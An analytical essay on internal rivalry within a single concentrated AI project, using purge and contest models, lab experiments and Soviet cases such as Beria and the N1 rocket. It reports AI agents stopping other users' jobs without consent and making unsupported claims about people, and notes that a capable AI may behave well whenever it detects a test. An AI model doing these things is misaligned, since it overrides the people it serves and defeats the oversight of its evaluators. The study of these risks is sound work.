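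All of these calculations assume that members know each other's powers until the leap begins. In practice, they might know only who is in a position to leap, and they could expel that person first. The most likely targets would be the people who run the training of new models, even if they had no ambition to rule. Knowing this, some might sprint in self-defence, and others might leave the project.

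#### Slow gains and committees

A slow, open growth in one member's power can still endanger the others. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) explains how a ruler who begins as first among equals can become unassailable in stages. The ruler's allies can punish a power grab only by rebelling, and they are never certain that a rebellion will succeed, so they may let a small grab pass. After several such grabs, they can no longer win. Svolik calls the earlier stage contested autocracy and the later one established autocracy. He classes Stalin's rule as contested before the purges of the 1930s and established afterwards. He expects few rulers to become established, since most who try provoke a rebellion first, but he expects it to happen in every kind of dictatorship.

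Boix and Svolik's model helps show when allies lose leverage over a ruler. Suppose it takes 60 per cent of all power to govern. A ruler with 30 per cent needs allies who hold another 30, and can't cheat them freely because the remaining 70 per cent is enough to govern under somebody else. Once the ruler passes 40 per cent, everyone else together has less than 60 and cannot govern without the ruler. Above 60 per cent, the ruler no longer needs allies. The allies' last chance to replace the ruler therefore comes well before the ruler can govern without them, and they may not recognise it at the time.

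AI could change these thresholds as well as the ruler's share of power. If AI systems did the work of many officials and guards, fewer people could stop the project by refusing to cooperate, so the share of power needed to govern might fall from 60 per cent to 50. A ruler with 50 per cent could then govern without allies.

Even allies who are strong enough to rebel have to do it together. In the model, each ally compares what the ruler pays with what a challenger promises, without knowing exactly what the challenger has promised the others. An ally who rebels alone is punished by the ruler, and one who stays loyal while the rest succeed gets nothing. When the uncertainty is small, the reward a challenger has to promise each ally equals the fraction of allies needed for success multiplied by the sum of the ruler's pay and the punishment for failure. If half the allies must join, the pay is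 1 and the punishment is 3, the challenger has to promise 2. If a guard force of AI agents meant that three quarters had to join, the challenger would have to promise 3. Harsher punishment or better pay from the ruler also raises the reward the challenger has to promise.

Committees can make power-sharing more stable by reducing secrecy. Regular meetings with fixed membership and rules let allies see what the ruler is doing, and a ruler's decision to stop calling them is itself informative. The allies are then less likely to rebel over a misunderstanding or to miss a real attempt to seize more power. In Boix and Svolik's data, leaders who govern through such institutions last longer and survive economic downturns more easily. But the institutions work only while the allies can still remove the ruler. Svolik notes that China's rules of collective leadership constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao,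 who led evenly balanced coalitions, but not Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping.

An AI project's committee could have more information to monitor than a politburo (the top committee of a communist party) had. Computers can log every training run, every copy of the model's weights and every change to the list of people with access. If no faction controlled the logging system, a committee that checked these logs daily could catch a three-week sprint that it would miss by meeting only once a month.

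### What a fight for control costs

The models of purges explain who survives but not how much effort members put into the struggle. Economists usually study that effort with a contest model, which Tullock also devised. Rivals spend money or effort to win a prize, nobody gets their spending back, and each rival's chance of winning equals their share of the total spent. For example, someone who does a third of the lobbying for a post has a one-in-three chance of getting it.

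Let the prize be worth 1, x be one rival's spending and X the total spending of all rivals. The rival's chance of winning is x/X, and an extra unit of spending raises it by (X − x)/X². Each rival keeps spending until this gain equals the cost of the unit, which is 1. With four equal rivals, X is 4x, so 3x/16x² = 1 and each spends 3/16. Together they spend 3/4 of the prize's value.

Merging the four rivals into one project leaves their total spending unchanged at 3/4 if they then fight over who controls it, because four people are still competing for a prize of 1. If the merger makes the prize larger, spending rises in proportion, so they would spend 1.5 on a prize of 2.

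Grouping rivals into teams can reduce the total resources they spend fighting each other. *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization* (Wärneryd, 1998) compares a country with one central government, where everyone fights over the national income, with a federation, where regions compete first and the people in each region then compete for their region's share. The federation wastes fewer resources on this competition.

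Suppose two teams of two compete, and the two members of the winning team then fight each other for a prize of 1. Each spends 1/4, so together they spend 1/2. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect to gain 1/4 after subtracting what they spent.

Winning the earlier contest between the teams is therefore worth only 1/4 to each member. If evenly matched teams each spend Y, an extra unit of spending raises a team's chance of winning by 1/(4Y). The member who pays for that unit counts only their own gain, so spending stops when 1/4 × 1/(4Y) = 1, which gives Y = 1/16. The two teams together spend 1/8, and the later fight adds 1/2, for a total of 5/8, compared with 3/4 when all four people fight at once.

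The whole saving comes from people leaving the work to their teammates. If the two members of each team acted in their joint interest, winning would be worth 1/2 to the pair. Each team would then spend 1/8 on the first contest, or 1/4 in all, and total spending would return to 3/4. A team loses the saving if it is united against its rivals or has a commander who can order everyone to contribute.

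The order of the fights matters too. In *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests*, Dasgupta and Gupta (2024) consider groups that fight internally before, during or after the external contest. In the example with two pairs, suppose each pair first fights over who will lead it, and only the two leaders compete for the prize. The leaders together spend 1/2 in the final contest, and each can expect a net gain of 1/4 from it. Each pair spends half of that 1/4 on choosing its leader, so the two pairs spend 1/4 in all, and the total is 3/4 again. Each leader fights the final contest alone, so neither can leave it to a teammate.

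When there are more rivals, dividing them into small teams reduces spending more. If sixteen people fight for one prize all at once, they spend 94 per cent of its value. If teams fight first and the winning team's members then fight each other, four teams of four spend about 80 per cent in total and eight teams of two about 72. Two teams of eight still spend 88 per cent, because the final fight has eight people in it.

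Inderst, Müller and Wärneryd (2007), in *Distributional Conflict in Organizations*, apply the same reasoning to companies. They find that a company with several divisions can spend less on power struggles than one with a single tier, partly because small numbers of people fight over only a fraction of the budget. This runs against the common assumption that more divisions mean more infighting because there are more bosses to influence. They use the finding to help explain why American corporations in the 1920s replaced departments organised by function, such as sales and manufacturing, with semi-independent divisions. Such companies still have conflict. In their example of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, the buyers who chose the goods and the managers who sold them became two powerful camps.

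For an AI project, how insiders compete matters more than how much total effort they put in. In the contest model, effort is wasted but otherwise harmless, which is roughly true of lobbying. But if insiders compete by training their own models or promising earlier dates, the same effort makes the work more rushed. A merger could therefore make the world safer without reducing total effort, by moving people out of rushed research and into politics.

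This complicates the case for divisions. Giving each team its own AI model, the obvious way to divide a laboratory, restores the separate frontiers that make races dangerous in the models of Gan and Polborn. Teams that specialise in different parts of one shared AI model, such as data, training and security, would avoid this. However, they would no longer be equal rivals for the same budget, and the security team might have an advantage in any final struggle that the others could not offset, however much they spent.

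### Loyal deputies and competent ones

Egorov and Sonin use a simple model of a ruler and a lieutenant to explain why rulers who fear a purge or a coup choose loyal subordinates over competent ones. The ruler faces a challenger who may be weak or strong. A weak challenger always fails, and a strong one succeeds only if the lieutenant changes sides. The lieutenant's job is to judge which kind the ruler faces, so that the ruler does not waste resources on weak challengers.

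All lieutenants recognise a strong challenge, but incompetent lieutenants mistake many weak challenges for strong ones. Let θ be the chance that a challenge is weak, λ the chance that the lieutenant recognises a weak challenge, and c the punishment for a failed betrayal. A lieutenant who believes a challenge is strong will change sides for any bribe larger than cθ(1 − λ)/(1 − θ).

For example, suppose half of all challenges are weak and the punishment is 10. If a lieutenant recognises only 20 per cent of the weak ones, a challenge that looks strong to them still has a 44 per cent chance of being weak, in which case the ruler will survive to punish them. They therefore demand a bribe of more than 8. A lieutenant who recognises 90 per cent of the weak ones can be far more confident, and will change sides for anything above 1. The difference between them is in how well they judge a challenge's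 strength, not in their character.

No contract can solve the problem, because a ruler who has lost power cannot punish the traitor. In a democracy or an ordinary company, a court could enforce the agreement whoever won. Egorov and Sonin still suspect that business leaders have the same fear. They suggest that the Goldman Sachs board's ousting of its chief executive, Jon Corzine, in 1999 may have led Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers to surround himself with incompetent loyalists before the financial crisis. This is a single anecdote, and Fuld may have had other reasons.

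*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) finds a similar preference for a different reason. In the model, subordinates choose how loyal to be, and those with good prospects elsewhere have less to lose if the ruler falls. A merger of all leading AI companies might weaken this effect, since a safety researcher would have no rival company to join. But another faction inside the project could still offer them a job.

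In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Scott Gehlbach describes a newer model, developed with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the threat comes from a deputy who may try to take the ruler's place. Most rulers in the model choose a deputy of middling ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. A very capable ruler can risk having a very capable deputy, and Gehlbach's example is Kemal Atatürk, who relied on İsmet İnönü for most of his fifteen years in power. A weak ruler, or one whose position is extremely valuable, may have no regular deputy, like Idi Amin in Uganda. Control of the only advanced AI would be an extremely valuable position, so the model implies that whoever held it might prefer to have nobody capable close to them.

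#### The person in charge of safety

The head of safety in an AI project would resemble Egorov and Sonin's lieutenant. To do the job well, they must know what the model can do, whether someone has trained a secret loyalty into it, and which controls would hold if a faction tried to seize it. A plotter needs almost the same knowledge, so an insecure director might give the post to somebody trustworthy who doesn't understand the tests very well. Safety would suffer even though nobody wanted to skip a precaution or finish ahead of a colleague.

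The harm from an incompetent head of safety depends on what kind of mistakes they make. In the model, incompetence leads only to false alarms, because every lieutenant recognises a real threat. A head of safety who made only that mistake would slow the project by delaying harmless systems. With misaligned AI, an incompetent tester is more likely to make the opposite mistake and approve a dangerous system, because a capable system may behave well whenever it detects a test. The model's conclusion about whom rulers appoint therefore applies to AI better than its assumption that incompetence leads only to false alarms.

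Using an AI system as the lieutenant, in the hope of getting both competence and obedience, would not resolve the director's dilemma. Someone competent would still have to check that the system was obedient, and the director would have the same reason to distrust that person. A more promising arrangement is for several founding states, instead of the director, to choose the head of safety jointly and guarantee that person's job and personal protection whoever leads the project. The director and any rival faction would then have less to offer the head of safety or threaten them with.

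Rulers who do not solve the problem tend to end up badly informed. Egorov and Sonin mention Nicolae Ceaușescu, who was filmed looking surprised by a hostile crowd in December 1989, and Vladimir Putin, who apparently relied on poor intelligence when he invaded Ukraine in 2022. Performance also seems to suffer more widely. According to *The Personalist Penalty*, a statistical comparison of economic growth under different kinds of government, slower growth in autocracies is concentrated in those where one person or a small elite holds power, while autocracies with working institutions grow about as fast as democracies. Growth isn't the same as progress in AI, but the pattern gives reason to doubt that an insecure ruler's AI project would move fast.

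#### How often insiders remove rulers

The fear behind such appointments is reasonable. Svolik counts 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and identifies how 303 of them fell. Insiders removed 205 of these, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

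Svolik calls all 205 removals coups, using the word broadly for any forced removal by someone in the leader's inner circle, the government or the security forces. Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 therefore counts, although no tanks were involved. The count leaves out leaders who died naturally in office or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. Insiders were therefore responsible for about two thirds of the cases in which a leader lost power against the rules, not for the removal of two thirds of all dictators.

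Colleagues removed most of the leaders in Svolik's count, so a director with no foreign rival left would still be likely to watch their own colleagues. The figures don't measure whether the plotters hurried or cut corners, and a coup can be over in an afternoon. Leaders who had already reduced their colleagues to dependants usually left office in some other way. Stalin died of a stroke, and a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein. With concentrated AI power, there would be no foreign army of comparable strength, so the only remaining threats to a director with dependent colleagues might be old age and the AI itself.

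## Experiments with people and AI agents placed in rivalry

People and AI agents in experiments compete for small stakes, but their situation can resemble rivalry inside an AI project, for instance when a rival gets ahead by taking risks or when only one colleague can win a bonus.

### Safe and unsafe moves in a two-player race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) report the experiment closest to the race models. They paired strangers online and asked each to play a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead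 at the end won a prize worth £2, and players who finished level split it.

A winner who had played Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race, a risk the loser did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

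Even with the 90 per cent maximum, a player could gain by being slightly reckless. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the prize is 100 points. Two players who always choose Safe each earn a point per round and split the prize, so each gets 59. If one plays Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. But if both play Unsafe throughout, each can expect about 7. The race models have much the same structure.

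The main analysis covers 338 people. On average they played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to be more cautious at 90 per cent than at 60, and people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict how they raced. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing how people behaved in the other two.

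The clearest of the other patterns was imitation. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players who began with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later. However, in a separate analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link with the opponent's last move was less than half as strong and just missed statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect how a pair started rather than a response to each new move.

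The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is even weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Nobody predicted either pattern in advance, so both need confirming in a new experiment.

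If imitation is real, it supports Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion that rivals may race or hold back depending on what they expect of each other. It also suggests that the first few moves matter, so a project's head would do well to set a common pace from the start.

The experiment doesn't show how much recklessness rivalry causes, because every participant had a rival. The unsafe option gave a higher payoff in each round, so people playing alone might have chosen it too.

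The risk in the experiment also fell on only one person, and a player who was behind could play Unsafe at no risk unless they caught up. A trailing faction would have no such protection, because a disaster caused by the leading faction would harm it too. This might make trailing factions more careful than the players were, since hurrying would add to a danger they already face. But they might also be less careful, because each would count only its own share of the loss, as in Gan's model. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

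### Effort and sabotage among colleagues

Economists have studied contests inside organisations for longer, usually to find out whether a prize for the best worker helps the employer. The prize may make people work harder, but it also gives them a reason to damage each other's work or reputation.

In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2007), Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm paid 160 students to prepare letters for posting. Groups of eight worked for half an hour, printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and filling them. In the simplest version, each student earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the second, the most productive student also won $25, more than twice what a typical student earned from the envelopes. The third version kept the prize, but the students' assessments of each other's work helped decide who won it. A postal worker later checked all the envelopes,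 which gave the experimenters an independent measure of how many each student had finished and how good they were.

With ordinary pay, students produced an average of 11.1 envelopes after the adjustment for quality. With the prize, the average rose to 12.3 when only the supervisor judged the work, but fell to 9.6 when colleagues' assessments counted too. In that last condition, students credited each other with about two fewer envelopes than the postal worker did, and in nine cases they reported that a colleague had produced none.

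Output fell mostly because the students did less work. Only 60 per cent of those in the third version expected their colleagues to report their output correctly, and when Carpenter et al. account for this expectation, the fall in output disappears. But the students reported their expectations at the end of the session, so some who had done little may have blamed their colleagues afterwards.

The prize did not lower the quality of the work when the supervisor alone judged it, but quality fell slightly when rivals judged each other. This suggests that competing divisions of an AI project should not certify each other's safety tests, and that an independent inspector might keep standards up while they compete. The comparison is imperfect, because a supervisor can see at a glance whether an address is legible, while an inspector may need months to find a hidden fault in an AI model. A division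 in a hurry could exploit that delay.

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, measured sabotage more directly. They divided 336 students into groups of one manager and three workers, and in most versions each group played 30 rounds. The manager chose the total pay and the gap between the winner's pay and the two losers' pay. Each worker then chose a level of effort from 0 to 100, which raised their own output, and a level of sabotage from 0 to 50, which lowered the output of both colleagues. Effort and sabotage both cost the worker money. Luck also affected output, so the hardest worker did not always win.

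| Gap between winner's and loser's pay | Change in effort | Change in sabotage | Change in output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | +7.1 | +4.4 | −1.5 |
| 96 | +13.4 | +5.3 | +2.8 |
| 144 | +17.6 | +6.4 | +4.9 |
| 192 | +20.9 | +8.2 | +4.7 |

The table compares each gap with equal pay. Workers tried harder as the gap grew, but the employer gained little, because each unit of sabotage hurt two people. At the largest gap, 20.9 extra units of effort produced fewer than 5 extra units of output, a gain too small to be statistically reliable. Managers chose the gaps, so some of the differences may come from the kind of group that had a large gap.

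These results support the race models' prediction that people compete harder when the difference between winning and losing is larger. They also suggest that much of the extra competition inside an organisation may be obstruction, which slows the work down. Obstruction could still make AI less safe, for instance if one division withheld test results that another needed.

Two small changes reduced sabotage. Workers chose about 2.6 fewer units of it when Harbring and Irlenbusch called it "sabotage" instead of using a neutral label. When all four members of a group could exchange messages, sabotage fell by 3.5 units and effort rose by more than 10. The groups often agreed on high, equal pay in return for hard work. But the benefits of talking had disappeared by the last round. The same might happen among insiders shortly before a seizure of power.

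Repeated contact may also restrain insiders before that point. *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments* (Vandegrift and Yavas, 2010) found that people who faced the same rival in a series of contests chose sabotage less often than people who kept meeting new ones. They also performed worse, mainly because the weaker participants did badly. A ruler who wants fast work might therefore keep reshuffling the rivals and accept more frequent sabotage.

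Rewards can increase effort even without rivalry. *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019) reports a field experiment in which a prize for the best worker increased working time and effort by more than 80 per cent compared with no bonus. Paying people for each unit of output had a similar effect. If an AI project hurries after its head introduces a prize, insiders might have hurried just as much for a reward that didn't depend on beating anyone.

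### AI agents that serve different people

AI agents would do much of the work in a future project, and they may behave differently from students. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving several users who need the same limited resource. In one, a single agent handled everyone's requests. In the other, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. The researchers tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios across four settings.

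The setting most like an AI project is a laboratory where between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget too small to run all their AI jobs, so somebody has to decide which jobs matter most. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the value of the best possible plan, and the separate agents achieved 30 per cent. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32 and 12 per cent.

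The separate agents were more often passive than aggressive. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. But agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per trial, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Trials with such interference usually had better results overall, perhaps because an agent was setting priorities.

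In another setting, agents arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a special request that affected the others. The single agent met the request about twice as often as separate agents did, and it did better even when the request concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medicine. In roughly two thirds to three quarters of trials with separate agents, at least one agent undid part of the request. Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the trials.

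Late message delivery explains part of what looks like haste and deception here. Another agent had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the system often didn't deliver it in time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed trials and blocked the final order until the agent had read all its messages, Opus 5 met the request in 73 per cent of them, compared with 46 per cent when they reran the trials unchanged.

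The agents had different users but no prize for beating each other. The single agent also had an advantage unrelated to rivalry, because it saw all the requests together. The study therefore shows that dividing work between representatives can go badly, but not that competition is the reason. Adding a lead agent to direct the others helped in the laboratory, but in an AI project the factions might fight over who instructs the lead.

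### Neglect of safety without a rival

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for neglected safety. All the agents in the study worked towards the same goals, with no rivals or competing users, yet teams often produced less safe work than a single agent running on the same model. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported such a gap, and the newer study investigates its cause.

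In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with the available patients, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Each team had a manager that split the work into eight parts, one per programmer.

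With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the program built by a team had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the one built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Each programmer worked on its own part, and often nobody tested whether the finished program missed sick patients. Team agents that noticed a problem were less likely to fix it than an agent working alone.

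Across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. The gap fell to 4 points after accounting for whether anyone tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, so these three behaviours explain 84 per cent of the gap. This is a statistical association, and another AI model judged the behaviours from the agents' records. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smaller (3 to 17 points), and the same behaviours helped to explain it for only one of the five models.

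Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. The best remedy was a written safety specification combined with a named safety lead with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

A large AI project could fail in the same way even if nobody in it wanted power. Merging several companies would create more teams, each responsible for a smaller part of the system. Engineers might then assume that a central safety office had checked the whole system, so skipped tests in a merged project would be weak evidence of an internal race.

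### Telling the two causes apart

The two studies most directly about safety cannot separate the effects of rivalry from those of diffusion of responsibility. In the race between pairs, each player controlled their own risk, so nobody could leave safety to a teammate. The sepsis task had no rival. The missing experiment would vary both rivalry and shared responsibility.

Researchers could give the sepsis task to four groups of teams. Some teams would work without a rival, and others would know that the hospital will adopt only the cheaper of two programs. Half the teams in each condition would have an appointed safety lead. If diffusion of responsibility is the main cause, appointing a safety lead should restore safety whether or not there is a rival. If rivalry is the main cause, teams with a rival should be less safe even when they have a safety lead, and the difference should grow with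 the prize. A simpler test would compare one agent working alone with one agent competing against another, since neither has a colleague to rely on.

The two causes would also leave different traces in a real organisation's records. When responsibility is unclear, people who notice a fault tend to ignore it or pass it to another office, and they have little reason to hide it. Rivals are more likely to know about the fault and conceal it, and to skip tests when a competitor is catching up. Investigators would therefore need to find out who knew about the fault, whom they told, and what they believed their rivals were doing.

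Both causes may operate together, and rivalry could then make a safety lead less effective as a remedy for diffusion. The safety lead in the sepsis task had no reason to favour one programmer over another. In a divided project, a lead who belonged to one faction might overlook that faction's faults or use safety objections to delay the others. Factions might also withhold their test results from a lead who belonged to none of them.

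## Case histories of rival programmes and successions within one state

Historians can sometimes establish who knew about a fault, whom they told and what they feared from their rivals. They usually do so decades later, relying on witnesses with reputations to protect. Cases from the Soviet Union, the United States and Nazi Germany cover all three forms of internal rivalry: a struggle over one shared programme, parallel programmes, and competition for a ruler's favour.

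### Beria and the hydrogen bomb

Stalin's heirs divided the main offices among themselves as he lay dying in March 1953. Georgy Malenkov became premier. Lavrenty Beria, who had run the Soviet atomic project since August 1945, took charge of the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which included the political police. On 26 June, army officers arrested him at a meeting of the Presidium, the party's top committee. The state executed him on 23 December, according to the Nuclear Museum.

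In July 1953, Malenkov told the party's Central Committee that Beria had ordered preparations for the first hydrogen bomb test on his own authority. The claim may be unreliable, because Malenkov had just helped to arrest Beria illegally and needed to justify it. If true, it is a clear case of one member of a ruling group hiding the most powerful technology of the day from the others.

The record of that meeting is a poor guide to what Beria did. Mark Kramer explains in the Cold War International History Project's *Bulletin 10* that the leaders settled nearly all the outcomes of such meetings beforehand and staged the debate to produce them. Speakers could edit their remarks afterwards, and senior officials then edited the whole transcript. According to the minutes translated as *Beria is Condemned* (1953), Shatalin listed the women's underwear found in Beria's office and read out a bodyguard's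 account of his affairs. Beria was not there to reply. In a letter to Malenkov from his cell, dated 1 July 1953, he called himself entirely guilty of bad behaviour towards Malenkov but insisted that he had worked to preserve the new leadership. His version is no more reliable than theirs, because he was pleading for his life.

Some evidence for the charge comes from outside the meeting. *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, Joseph Torigian's study of Soviet and Chinese power struggles, cites the memoirs of Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the bomb. Sakharov was shocked to learn that Malenkov had known nothing about the work before the arrest, because Beria's immediate circle kept all the information to itself. Sakharov had no part in the plot and no obvious reason to help Malenkov. The nuclear official Vasily Makhnev also said that Beria had made several decisions about nuclear work and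 rocket tests without telling the government, but Makhnev said this after the arrest, when anyone who had worked for Beria had good reason to denounce him.

Beria therefore probably did conceal the work from Malenkov, but it is less clear that he did so because of the succession. Siegelbaum's *Hydrogen Bomb* dates the start of work on the bomb to 1946, and the secrecy Stalin had imposed against foreign spies would also have kept most of his ministers from knowing about it. Beria may simply have left that secrecy in place when it began to suit him.

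There is no good evidence that the test was rushed. It went ahead on 12 August 1953, nearly seven weeks after Beria's arrest, and Malenkov could have postponed it if he had thought it reckless or premature. In a telegram of 9 August, the British ambassador, A. Gascoigne, reported Malenkov's boast that the United States no longer had a monopoly of the hydrogen bomb. Malenkov's complaint seems to have been about who ordered the test. Neither side is known to have argued about its safety, so the case provides no evidence on whether rivalry leads to cuts in precautions.

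#### Why his colleagues moved against him

The choice of Beria as the victim fits the coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, in which weaker members combine to expel the strongest. Pavel Sudoplatov, a senior officer in Beria's ministry, thought the prestige of the atomic programme was the main reason for Beria's fall. Torigian gives more weight to the police, who could arrest the other leaders, listen to their conversations and search the archives for evidence of their past crimes. He finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup. Molotov, the foreign minister, later called the accusation foolishness, but said the leaders had believed it and could not take the risk.

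Beria had tried hard to be liked. He released Molotov's wife from prison the day after Stalin's funeral, cleared the name of another leader's dead brother and suggested building country houses for the elite. He also ended some of the worst abuses of Stalin's rule, but the popularity of these reforms alarmed his colleagues further. His efforts to win goodwill did not help him, and goodwill makes no difference in the coalition model either.

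Several leaders would apparently have settled for reducing Beria's power. Lazar Kaganovich claimed to have suggested this, Anastas Mikoyan said he had agreed only to move Beria to the oil industry, and a draft of Malenkov's speech proposed the same transfer. But nobody could safely start negotiating. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that as soon as they raised the matter, Beria could have ordered his guards to arrest them. This problem doesn't arise in the model, because a majority there can act at once.

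They also had to find that majority without being able to speak freely. When Khrushchev went to sound out Kliment Voroshilov, Voroshilov began by loudly praising Beria, so Khrushchev kept quiet about the plot. Khrushchev and Malenkov would not talk in Malenkov's home for fear of hidden microphones, though there turned out to be none. Witnesses disagree about who supported the arrest, and Malenkov's former assistant claimed that Malenkov had acted almost alone.

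Votes alone would not have removed Beria. Malenkov admitted in 1957 that the plotters had no force of their own and had relied on the army. At least one marshal refused to help. Those who agreed waited in a nearby room for a signal, while tank divisions moved into Moscow and other officers replaced the Kremlin guards. The plot worked because the Soviet Union had a second armed organisation that Beria did not control and whose commanders hated him. The directors of an AI project might be in the plotters' position if one colleague ran both the most capable model and the systems that monitored staff. If AI agents under that colleague also guarded the buildings, there might be no equivalent of the army to call.

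The remaining group was not stable. Malenkov and Molotov lost their positions in turn, and in 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues removed him too. This looks more like Tullock's series of purges than the stable coalition that far-sighted players should form. However, these later losers were not killed. They had less to fear from a colleague's victory than Beria's generation had under Stalin, and according to the race models, such a change should make rivals less desperate.

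### The Soviet moon programme

Soviet rocket designers competed for contracts and money, and losing seldom put their lives at risk. In *Fighting Each Other* (2014), the historian Asif Siddiqi describes something close to a market inside the state. Rival design bureaus sent proposals to the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised weapons work. The chief designers exaggerated what their rockets could do and how soon they would be ready. The commission had little expertise in space and feared offending the designers' patrons, so it often approved several proposals for the same job. In one case, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev could not decide between missiles from Vladimir Chelomei and Mikhail Yangel and funded both, at a cost of billions of roubles.

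Sergei Korolev, who had launched the first satellite, designed the N1, the rocket meant to take a Soviet cosmonaut to the moon. He wanted engines that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, a combination that lifts more for its weight. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, insisted on toxic propellants that can be stored at ordinary temperatures. The army preferred these because a missile could stand fuelled and ready, whereas early versions of Korolev's R-7 missile took up to 20 hours to prepare. Glushko was already supplying such engines for other missiles and could have reused their designs for the N1.

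Korolev and Glushko argued from late 1960 until July 1962, when a commission under Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, voted unanimously for Korolev's choice. Glushko had pointed out that the Americans were moving their missiles to storable propellants, and Korolev had replied that 95 per cent of American engine work used liquid oxygen. Officials could not easily check either claim. The race with the United States had given each side an argument to use against the other. If a single group controlled advanced AI, its factions would have no outside rival to cite, though they might instead claim that only their own programme could prevent some danger.

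Glushko refused to accept the decision. Khrushchev invited both men and their wives to his country house but failed to reconcile them. The engine work went instead to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer who had never flown a rocket engine. Glushko then spent years criticising Kuznetsov's work and proposing alternatives to the N1, first with Yangel and later with Chelomei. The government funded the Chelomei plan while more than 500 organisations were working on the N1, and did not cancel that plan until 1968.

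Korolev and Chelomei also competed over a separate project to fly cosmonauts around the moon without landing. In *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), his earlier history of the Soviet space programme, Siddiqi reports that officials ordered them to work out how to unify the vehicle for that flight with the one for landing. Another commission then examined the state of the work at both bureaus.

#### The missing ground test

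The clearest cut to precautions was the decision not to build a stand for ground-firing the N1's whole first stage. Boris Chertok, Korolev's deputy for control systems, describes the dispute in his memoir *Rockets and People*, which NASA published in English. Another deputy, Leonid Voskresensky, estimated that the stand would cost 100 million roubles and take at least three or four years, so testing could not begin before 1968. Korolev rejected the stand. When Chertok raised the matter around the end of 1964, Korolev said he understood the benefits perfectly well, but they had no right to ask for the stand if they wanted to produce the rocket at all.

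Chertok had good reason to ask, because even well-tested engines caused failures in at least two launches out of a hundred, and the latest design had 42 engines on its three stages. If each engine fails independently in 2 per cent of launches, at least one will fail in 57 per cent of launches. The engineers therefore designed a system to detect a failing engine and shut it down, but it needed four or five hundredths of a second to act. Chertok warned Korolev that it would be too slow to shut down an engine that exploded in thousandths of a second.

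All four launches of the N1 moon rocket, between 1969 and 1972, failed. The first was in February 1969, about a year after testing on the stand might have begun, although the stand could easily have been late too. The stand's estimated cost was about 2 per cent of the 4.5 billion roubles that Soviet journalists later reported for the whole moon programme. Skipping the test saved little in the end, but Korolev couldn't have known how late the rocket would be.

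Korolev's fear of rivals is clearer in what he told his staff to hide. When Keldysh's experts were about to review the controls of the lunar spacecraft, Korolev told Chertok not to stir anything up. He said they had to show that there were no disagreements, because certain "friends" were waiting to declare that the work was falling apart. He was asking Chertok to conceal disagreements from the people responsible for checking a dangerous design, and he gave rivalry as the reason. This account rests on the memory of Chertok, a loyal deputy who reconstructed the conversation decades later without notes.

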